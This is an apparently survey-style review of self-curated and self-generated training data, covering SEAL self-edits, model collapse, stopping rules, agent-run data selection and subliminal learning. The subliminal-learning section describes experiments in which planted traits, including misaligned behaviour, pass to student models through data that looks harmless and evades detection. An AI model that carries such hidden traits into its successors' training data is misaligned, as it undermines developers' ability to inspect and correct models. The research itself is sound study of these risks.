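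The reply is convincing for ranking models but less so for choosing training data. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rival answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, only the model will be right on about 36 and only the rival on about 6. If the model judges the answers and always picks its own, it will be right in 36 of those 42 cases, or 86%. But the six it gets wrong are the only ones where training on the rival's answer could have corrected a mistake. This may have happened when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged its own replacement labels for emails in Chen and Mueller's experiment.

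In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model judges only its own responses, so it cannot favor them over another model's. It may still give higher scores to the responses most typical of its own style or mistakes.

### Agreement with people and training value

All these comparisons use human judgement as the standard. The purpose of training data is to produce a good model, and people may be poor at predicting which data will do that.

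Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a way to compare methods of selecting pre-training data. Researchers choose a subset of a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, train a model on it with a fixed recipe, and score the model on up to 53 tests. Because the recipe is fixed, differences in score should mostly reflect the data. They conclude that human judgements of quality are of only limited use for identifying good training data.

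They also compared automatic filters using models with 1.4 billion weights. The score below averages 22 of the tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

| How the filter chooses pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules and removal of duplicates only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank (how likely other pages are to link to them) | 26.1 |
| A language model's view of whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
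| Pages that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| A simple word-based classifier | 30.2 |

Choosing pages by links, which are a rough record of what people think is worth reading, made the model worse. Choosing them by asking a language model helped, but less than using the simple classifier. Li, Fang and colleagues did not repeat the runs enough to establish how much scores vary between them, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

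The classifier's success depended on the examples of good text it learned from. With 7-billion-parameter models, using Wikipedia as the example of good text gave a score of 35.7, while using instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms gave 41.0, though most people would probably call Wikipedia the better source. Adding a mixture of Wikipedia, books, code and other supposedly high-quality sources to the best filtered dataset lowered a smaller model's score from 31.1 to 29.9.

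FineWeb-Edu, the dataset built from Llama 3's ratings of educational value, also did worse than the classifier's selection. After training on about 280 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.3% on MMLU with FineWeb-Edu and 50.8% with the classifier's selection. The datasets' makers also extracted and cleaned the text differently, so the ratings may not explain the whole gap.

These results concern pre-training, where a filter chooses among billions of pages. Human judgement may be more useful for choosing a few thousand fine-tuning examples. Still, the results weaken both sides' use of agreement as evidence, because a model can choose good or poor training data whether or not it agrees with human annotators.

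A curator, human or AI, can get a fairly good idea of how useful a dataset is by training a small model on it, which takes less compute than training a large one. Li, Fang and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing data at several model sizes. Scores from models with 412 million weights had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from models with 7 billion, and for models with 2.8 billion weights the correlation was 0.98.

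## A model trained to write its own fine-tuning data

Training a model on a dataset is a direct way to find out how useful the data is. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to filter training data that a model writes for itself. In the paper's method, SEAL, a copy of the model trains on the data, and the researchers check whether the copy does better on a test. The data that helped most then becomes an example of what the model should write, without anyone rating how accurate or well written it looks.

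### The two loops

Zweiger and colleagues call each piece of this data a self-edit. It can contain training examples, training settings, or both.

Suppose a passage says that the bridge at Harwick opened in 1931 after four years of work and replaced a ferry. The inner loop turns the passage into new weights:

1. Write. The model reads the passage and lists its implications. It might write "Work on the Harwick bridge began around 1927" and "Before 1931, people crossed the river at Harwick by ferry."
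2. Train. A copy of the model trains on these lines and the passage. It uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones.
3. Test. The copy answers questions such as "What did the Harwick bridge replace?" without seeing the passage. GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, marks the answers against known ones.

The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits, not to remember the passages. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits. The researchers run the inner loop three times on each self-edit and average the scores. They keep the best self-edit for each passage and discard the edited copies of the model. Then they fine-tune the model to write the 50 chosen self-edits when given the matching passages.

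This is the ReST-EM procedure that Singh and colleagues used on maths solutions, with self-edits in place of solutions. A self-edit gets a reward of 1 if training on it improves the model's answers and 0 if it doesn't, but in the experiment with passages only the best of the five self-edits gets a 1.

The reward for a self-edit depends on the model's current weights as well as the edit itself, whereas a maths answer is correct whichever model wrote it. Notes that help the model now may not help it after another round of training, so it has to write and test new ones each round. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more complex reinforcement learning methods, but training was unstable.

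SEAL still needs an answer key, but uses it to test the copy of the model trained on the data rather than to check the data itself. If the model wrote that the Harwick ferry was dangerous, which the passage doesn't say, the self-edit could still be rewarded as long as the copy trained on it answered the questions correctly.

### Absorbing facts from text

The researchers ran two rounds of the outer loop with Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD. They then tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions, first training a separate copy on each passage and then training one copy on all 200. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage in the prompt.

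| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely improved accuracy, presumably because the model got better at continuing the passage in its original wording rather than at answering questions about it. Adding implications that the model itself had written raised accuracy by 6.2 points, and training the model to write better ones raised it by another 7.3.

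On single passages, the data written by a model with 7 billion weights and the data written by GPT-4.1 effectively tied, with a difference of about seven questions out of 974. The comparison attracted attention because the 7-billion-weight model seemed to write better data than a much stronger one.

SEAL's advantage over GPT-4.1 on 200 passages is also in doubt. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) attributes different results to SEAL's researchers, presumably from a later version of the SEAL paper, in which training changed all the weights. With 200 passages, GPT-4.1's data gave 59.4% and SEAL's gave 58.2%. With 2,067 passages, the scores were 49.2% and 46.4%. The untrained model's data gave lower scores than SEAL's in both cases, at 50.6% and 43.4%. So there is good evidence that the outer loop improved the model's data, but not that this data was better than GPT-4.1's.

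Zweiger and colleagues also repeated the single-passage experiment with other instructions for writing the self-edit.

| Instruction | Before the outer loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
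| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Asking for a long list helped more than running two rounds of the outer loop with the original instruction. In one example from the paper, the self-edits also became much longer during training, so the model probably learned in part just to write more. This also makes the comparison with GPT-4.1 less informative, because GPT-4.1 had only the original instruction. A fairer test would have asked it for rewrites too.

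Still, the outer loop helped with all five instructions. Zweiger and colleagues report gains of roughly 6 to 11 points, although the gain for the long list was only 2.5. Improvement across several instructions is better evidence for the method than a narrow win over GPT-4.1.

### Learning puzzles from a few examples

The second experiment used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles unrelated to the school science test with the same abbreviation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

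Here the model filled in a short form that controlled how a copy of it would train on the puzzle's own examples, and wrote no examples itself. Using four switches, it could have ordinary software add altered versions of the examples, such as rotated or resized grids. The model also chose the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes through the data, and whether to train on all the text or only the solutions.

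The target model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles. The researchers kept the self-edits that led a copy of the model to the right solution, except those that needed too many training steps. After one round of the outer loop, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles.

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
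| Examples in the prompt, no training | 0 |
| Self-edits before the outer loop | 20 |
| Self-edits after the outer loop | 72.5 |
| Best settings chosen by people | 100 |

These scores cover only ARC puzzles that the model could solve after training with good settings. Zweiger and colleagues selected these puzzles because most of ARC is too hard for such a small model. They chose the eight test puzzles the same way, which is why the human settings score 100%.

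The 72.5% is 29 successes in 40 attempts at only eight puzzles. Since one fixed group of settings chosen by humans solved all eight, the model may have learned just one fairly good way to fill in the form. That is useful, but the experiment can't show whether the model learned to tailor its training to each puzzle.

### Repeating and extending the experiment

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated the passage experiment with Qwen3-8B, a newer reasoning model. They left the original passage out of the training data so that any gain would come from what the model wrote.

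With the implications instruction, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4% over four rounds, well below SEAL's original results. With rewriting, accuracy began at 50.3% but fell to 40.7%. The outer loop made the model worse at writing rewrites, even though the loop had selected self-edits that helped.

This may be partly because SEAL tests each self-edit but doesn't check whether the retrained model writes better self-edits for new passages. Cheong and colleagues noticed that the rewrites became shorter over the rounds. They suggest that long rewrites contain more small factual errors, so the loop came to favour short, safe ones that left out facts.

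Besides changing the model and removing the passage, Cheong and colleagues kept two self-edits per passage instead of one, used a different model to mark answers, and reused training settings that suited the older Qwen model. Any of these changes could have contributed to the decline, so the result is not a clean failure to replicate SEAL.

They also had the model generate its own instructions for writing self-edits. Without a record of earlier attempts, it converged on metaphors and paradoxes, and accuracy stayed below 29%. When the prompt included the best and worst earlier instructions, starting with four from SEAL, accuracy peaked at 45.1% and then declined. By then the model's instructions had become almost identical, and none led to higher accuracy than simply asking for rewrites.

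Tang and colleagues question whether better notes are the best way to improve the results. They trained a model by reinforcement learning to answer questions about passages it had already absorbed, and recorded how this changed its weights. They then added the same change to copies that had trained on new passages:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{new passage}} + (\theta_{\text{after RL}} - \theta_{\text{before RL}})$$

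This raised accuracy on single passages from 39.7% to 56.9% using implications written by the untrained model. Tang and colleagues compare this with SEAL's 47.0% and suggest that the main difficulty may be using new facts rather than writing good training data. But SEAL reached 55.6% with its best instruction, so the two approaches are much closer than that comparison implies.

### Forgetting earlier edits

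Each of SEAL's main tests starts from a model without earlier edits. A model that kept learning would have to absorb one passage after another without losing what it already knew. When Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a short series of passages, accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but didn't collapse.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, ran a longer test with 100 passages. All the methods trained on the same implications, which a SEAL-trained model had written in advance. In the researchers' own method, SCoL, the model chooses which of its 28 layers to update for each passage. The reward for a choice after passage $t$ is

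$$r = \text{Acc}_t - \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}(b_s - \text{Acc}_s)$$

where $\text{Acc}_s$ is the current accuracy on passage $s$ and $b_s$ is the accuracy just after the model learned it. The reward therefore falls when an update damages earlier knowledge.

| Method | Accuracy just after each edit (%) | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28.2 | 28.2 |
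| SEAL | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| Always updating the last 10 layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

The penalty helped, but a fixed rule preserved earlier knowledge almost as well as SCoL did. More importantly, the unedited model did better on the earlier passages than any edited model, and after 100 edits even SCoL had lost more than it had gained.

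*STABLE* (2025) describes another safeguard, a gate that measures how much each new self-edit damages earlier knowledge and rejects edits that exceed a threshold, which is 7% in the version based on exact-match accuracy. The tests covered sequences of only eight passages, and the main results use the better of two evaluations of each gate.

In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs that changed its own weights directly, without fine-tuning. In each of five generations, it wrote eight candidate edits, and a gate kept only the one that most improved accuracy on 500 hidden maths problems. Accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with no gain in the last generation. Choosing the best of eight favours lucky candidates, so a separate set of 500 problems gives a fairer measure. On that set, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or by about seven problems.

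### Scoring a self-edit

Checking an answer against a key takes almost no computing time, but scoring a self-edit means training and testing a model. Zweiger and colleagues report that this took 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. One round on passages required 750 such runs, which took about six hours on two high-end processors. A large model or a long document would require much more computation.

SEAL also gives a single reward to the whole self-edit, so a useless line can be rewarded along with the good lines around it. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how each training example affects the target model and reward the data-writing model accordingly. In one demonstration, fine-tuning on the resulting examples embedded a QR code in the target model's weights. Rewarding data for its effects can evidently control a model precisely,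 whether or not the effects are useful.

The outer loop needs questions with known answers, and this requirement is harder to avoid. SQuAD supplies about five per passage, but most documents come with none. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. A model that misread the passage might then put the same mistake into both the training data and the test.

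Wang and colleagues tried a reward that needs no questions. It measures how much more probable the text becomes after an update, with a penalty if earlier text becomes less probable. They split long documents into pieces, updated the model on each piece in turn, and then tested it with questions without showing it the document. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, SCoL answered 42.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.0% for the original model with the whole document in its prompt. On documents up to twice as long, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%, while updating the model on each piece without choosing layers gave 23.0%.

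The tests used 40 shorter documents and 20 longer ones, so the small differences could be due to chance. The reward also measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether it can use the information. In SEAL's experiment, training on the passage alone, which has much the same objective, raised accuracy by less than one point.

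## What repeated rounds of self-training pass on

SEAL's outer loop ran for only two rounds, and its model already lost earlier knowledge when it absorbed one passage after another. If a model curated training data for itself or its successors over many rounds, other faults could build up, including some too slight to notice in any single example. In 2023, Pope described several ways this might happen.

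### Drift that no single example reveals

Suppose a model cleans its training data by removing texts it finds factually implausible, and it is slightly more likely to disbelieve texts favourable to a particular group of people than texts hostile to it. Each removal may look defensible. But if 90% of the hostile texts and only 80% of the favourable ones survive each round, the ratio of hostile to favourable texts rises by 12.5% per round. After ten rounds, a dataset that began evenly split is about 76% hostile. This calculation assumes that the filter stays the same, but Pope expected each new model to be more biased than the last because of its training data.

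Pope thought the same feedback could strengthen any mild belief or preference, including a preference for a style. A model that rewrites texts to improve their quality may replace a wide range of dialects and styles with the few it favours. Pope suggested ChatGPT's tendency to write all its poems in one style might be an early example.

Words could also drift from their meanings. A model trained on human text writes code to sort a list when asked to, because such requests usually come before such code in that text. If it then learns mostly from its own text, there is less to keep its words tied to what people mean by them. Pope gave the example of a model trained to solve maths problems that made more mistakes in its written steps even as its final answers improved. Pope also worried that a model's values might drift, since developers train models to behave well in single interactions, not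 to stay the same through many rounds of retraining.

Researchers have since tested some of these ideas more directly than others. Runaway feedback can occur, as when training on majority votes led a model to answer 1 to every question. The evidence that words lose their meaning is weaker. Some of STaR's rationales didn't match their answers, but this happened on particular kinds of question and doesn't show a general change in what the model's words meant. Loss of variety is the best-studied danger.

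### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. They first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these unfiltered continuations, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

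The paper reports perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. The paper reports that training on generated text worsened the score by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means perplexity rose to between 54 and 62. The later models were therefore much worse than the one trained on real articles, but still better than OPT-125m before fine-tuning.

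The text got stranger over the generations. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about Revival architecture. The ninth-generation model instead wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later models wrote more of the text that was most probable under the first model, so variety shrank. At the same time, errors from earlier generations accumulated, so the later models wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled.

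Some of the narrowing probably came from the way Shumailov and colleagues generated text. They used beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable, so it favours typical text even in a single round.

### Why variety shrinks

Even a model that copied its training data perfectly would lose variety, because each round uses only a sample. If 1% of texts are in an unusual style and the next model trains on 200 texts drawn at random, the chance that none are in that style is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. A model trained on no examples of the style won't write in it, so the style will be missing from every later round too.

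The same thing happens to a spread of numbers. Suppose that a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) describes people's heights. A "model" of the heights is just a mean and a variance, and a round of training consists of drawing $n$ heights from the current curve and fitting a new curve to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the variance that makes the sample most probable, is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar x)^2$$

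where $\bar x$ is the sample's own mean. The heights lie a little closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}\right] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\hat\sigma^2_t$$

With 100 heights, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, $0.99^{100}$ leaves about 37% of it.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the average but doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero if the rounds continue forever. This happens because random rises and falls multiply. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance, even though the two changes average to zero.

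The proof assumes that each model is trained only on data from the model before it. (*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a notation error in this part of the original article.) Few real training loops meet this condition, and many use far larger samples. With 8,000 samples per round, 15 rounds would remove only about 0.2% of the variance. Text is much more complicated than height, and a rare style can vanish long before the average changes. Still, if a loop with thousands of examples narrows sharply within 15 rounds, its filter or reward is a more likely cause than sampling error.

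### Keeping real data and checking generated data

An obvious remedy is to keep some of the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued for this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where generated data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it.

The height example shows how little real data this can take. If 10 of the 100 heights in each round are fresh measurements of real people and 90 come from the model, the expected variance stops falling at about 95% of its original value, because the real measurements keep pulling the curve back. Shumailov and colleagues similarly added a random 10% of the original articles in each generation and saw only minor degradation. But they also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not be the only reason.

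Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny share of generated data can cause collapse, which seems to contradict this (cited in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). But "collapse" there means that adding more training data stops improving the model. Real data could keep a model from getting worse each round, and the model could still learn less than it would have from a larger real dataset.

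Another reply, from *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024), is to check the generated data with a verifier before training on it. Shumailov and colleagues had no such check, so the text about jackrabbits stayed in the training data. Most of the loops in earlier experiments did include a check, which makes them less vulnerable to accumulating errors than the headline result suggests.

A verifier is less help with variety, because it can only choose from what the model writes. If the model no longer produces one of two good methods for solving a problem, filtering can't restore it. The quality of the verifier also matters, since the narrowing that Song and colleagues saw with a model as judge didn't occur with an answer key.

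### Whether another round still teaches anything

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for a way to tell when a loop is running out of new material. After each round they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers. This small model then scores the next round's text by how hard it is to predict. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is the average negative log-probability per token that it gives to a dataset $D$, the "learnable information gain" of round $t$ is

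$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

where the small model has trained on $D_{t-1}$. The gain is positive when the new round contains patterns that the previous one lacked.

In R-Zero, a model invents questions and trains on its own majority answers. The researchers ran it for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at round 4. The table shows results on 500 held-out MATH problems, with eight attempts at each.

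| Round | Average accuracy of one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in eight attempts (%) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

By the last round, the model had lost nearly half of the variety in its correct solutions and a third of its accuracy. In Song and colleagues' experiments, only variety fell.

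The trend is more informative than the accuracies. In the paper's main comparison, the same untrained model scores 68% on MATH and R-Zero raises it to 79%, far above anything in this table. Stricter marking may explain the gap, since this run counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues tracked six methods for 15 rounds each, and in all of them accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. The methods included STaR and Absolute Zero, which both use an outside verifier, so even a verifier doesn't guarantee that a loop can continue without losing accuracy.

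In every case, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once the gain had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for running all 15 rounds. The best possible stopping points would have added less than a percentage point. The rule needs no known answers, whereas Shafayat and colleagues had to hold back a small answer key to know when to stop.

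The measure has a blind spot, though. If the small model fitted the data perfectly, the gain would equal

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$, KL measures how far it has moved from the previous one, and the entropy $H$ measures variety. Suppose that a model uses four methods equally often and then narrows to two of them. The KL term is $\log 2$ and the entropy falls by $\log 2$, so the gain is zero. A gain of zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that half the variety has just disappeared. Nor does a high gain mean that the new material is correct, since fresh nonsense is also hard to predict.

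After the loop stopped, adding outside examples that resembled the model's failures and differed from what it had already written raised its average maths score from 53.6% to 55.7%. This fits the view that a loop needs outside input.

### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Collapse at least makes a model measurably worse. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from another model's data with no drop in performance to give it away, and called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

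1. Give the teacher a trait. A standing instruction tells a model that it loves owls, for example, and thinks about them all the time.
2. Write. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers, adding up to ten numbers between 0 and 999 to each.
3. Filter. A program discards anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers. Of 30,000 sequences, 10,000 go into the training set.
4. Train. A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, learns to write these sequences. This is the student.
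5. Compare. A control student trains in the same way on numbers from a model that had no special instruction. The researchers then ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

The effect can be very large. When the teacher's instruction was about Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Students also learned the teacher's attitude to a topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and in 3% when the teacher hated it.

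A reader could not have caught this by checking the examples. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher model that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or chains of thought, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour rather than a favourite animal. Rationales like those STaR collects could therefore carry traits unrelated to whether the answers are right.

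The results varied widely, however. Chess moves carried preferences more weakly than numbers did. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the trait change the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. For any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

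$$\Delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J_x \delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher's weights, never away from them, whatever the input is. This also moves the student, to some extent, towards the teacher's love of owls. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then respond differently to each change in the weights. It also fits a teacher that acquired its trait by fine-tuning better than one that was only given an instruction, because an instruction doesn't change the weights.

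In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, traits generally did not pass between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on pairs of small models that differed in initial weights, in pre-training data or its order, or in both. They trained many students on filtered numbers and counted those that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column covers only those students.

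| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control (%) | Median gain in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo: different initial weights and data | 37 | 2.5 |

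The effect doesn't require a shared start, but in Pythia it is far stronger with one. This result is fairly secure, since chance would very rarely produce so many successes in any of these groups. The size of the effect is less certain, because the largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text.

Starting from the same model as the teacher matters less when the student is trained on more of what the teacher computes. In another kind of distillation, the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage.

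Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and that SEAL also uses. The effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. It was also fragile, depending heavily on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, and in 0.9% when the test used a different one. Tang, Anand and Paulo did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so "artifact" is probably too strong a word.

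Researchers also disagree about which property of the numbers carries the trait, which makes it hard to design a better filter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. But when Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only how often each number occurred, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Shuffling also preserves those frequencies, so it would be a poor defence for the Pythia models.

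### When a model curates for itself or its successor

A model that trains on its own unfiltered text already has whatever traits the text carries, so subliminal learning gives it nothing new. The risk is greater in procedures such as STaR, ReST-EM and DeepSeek's training of R1, which train an earlier model on data from a later one. The two models share the same starting weights, the condition under which traits pass most easily. If one version acquired an unwanted trait, restarting from a clean copy might not remove it, because the training data could pass it on even if every solution were correct.

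This would be less of a risk when developers train a successor from new initial weights on filtered text, if the small models in these experiments are a good guide. Traits that show in the meaning of the text could still be passed on. Tang, Anand and Paulo note two papers in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered natural-language text, which can carry far more than a list of numbers.

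None of these experiments shows a model deciding to influence its successor. The researchers planted each trait, usually a harmless and very strong preference, and a single teacher wrote the whole training set. A slight bias a model acquired by accident might be passed on much more weakly, and mixing in data from other sources would presumably dilute it.

Pope worried that mild preferences would grow from round to round. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested this by passing seven traits through repeated rounds of subliminal learning. The traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This is encouraging because a growing trait would probably come with visible damage. But the result could be different if the model also judged its own data. If it preferred examples that expressed the trait, each round would make those examples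 more likely, as happened with the hostile texts.

Because the data can look harmless, it makes sense to inspect the trained model too. A control student's preference for owls will show up only if somebody asks about animals. Pope proposed a broader comparison: sample many conversations from the model before and after training, group them by subject, and have another model describe each group. If 90% of the texts in a group praising geese came from the newer model, training has probably increased its preference for geese. Pope acknowledged that such groups often form around quirks of phrasing and can mix opposite opinions, so a real change in the model's behaviour might be scattered across many of them.

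## AI agents that select training data from a fixed pool

In most of the earlier experiments, people designed the filter and a model at most applied it. For instance, ChatGPT rated the Alpaca examples, but researchers had chosen the scale and the cut-off. A human data curator, by contrast, looks through the data, tries a rule, trains a model on the result, tests it, and then tries something else.

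Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave AI agents the whole job of selecting training data from a fixed pool. Their benchmark, Curation-Bench, uses general-purpose coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that have no special training in data curation.

### The task

The pool is LLaVA-665K, a public collection of 665,298 training examples. Most are short conversations about an image. More than half use everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and others are about book covers, text in pictures, or objects in scenes. About 6% have no image.

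The target model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights and answers questions about images. In each round, the agent works through the following steps:

1. Inspect. The agent looks through the pool and the results of earlier rounds.
2. Select. It writes a policy, which is a program that picks 10,000 examples.
3. Submit. Software checks the format and compares the examples with the test questions. It blocks the set if at least 10% are exact copies or 20% are close ones.
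4. Train. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the 10,000 examples once, with settings that the agent can't change.
5. Test. The model takes eight tests of image understanding, and the agent sees each score and the average.

A session normally has ten rounds, and its result is the highest average score from any round. The training settings are fixed for the same reason as in *DataComp-LM*. The agents ran the process reliably, causing fewer than 10 crashes in more than 500 rounds.

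### Most of the gain from 1.5% of the data

The table gives the average score on the eight tests. Each agent's figure is the mean of three sessions. ICONS and ARDS are published selection methods. The last column shows each selection's improvement as a share of the improvement from training on the whole pool.

| Training data | Score | Share of the full gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0 |
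| 10,000 random examples, average of ten draws | 31.9 | 37 |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten draws | 32.5 | 45 |
| 10,000 from ARDS | 33.2 | 53 |
| 10,000 from ICONS | 33.3 | 54 |
| 10,000 chosen by Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 48 |
| 10,000 chosen by Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 | 53 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59 |
| The whole pool | 37.1 | 100 |

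The figure for Claude Code comes from

$$\frac{33.7 - 28.8}{37.1 - 28.8} = \frac{4.9}{8.3} \approx 59\%$$

and 10,000 examples are 1.5% of the pool. This sounds like a triumph of selection, but a random 1.5% already achieves 37% of the gain on average. As with Self-Instruct, almost any examples probably help at first. Claude Code's choices added the other 22 percentage points.

The search also used more data than the winning set contains. Ten rounds of 10,000 examples take about as much training as one round of 100,000, and training on 100,000 random examples also scored 33.7. An agent therefore saves training overall only if someone reuses its selection, for example to train several models.

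### One search, step by step

Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each round as "new" (a different kind of method), "grounded" (justified by evidence), "effective" (improved the score) or "shallow" (a small reaction to the last result with little reasoning behind it). One of Claude Code's sessions began with a random selection that scored 32.38.

| Round | Policy | Score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
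| 1 | Balance the groups, add more text in pictures, drop examples without images | 33.06 | New, grounded, effective |
| 2 | Balance the groups, prefer the longest responses | 32.88 | New, shallow |
| 3 | Balance the groups, restore 500 examples without images | 32.06 | Shallow |
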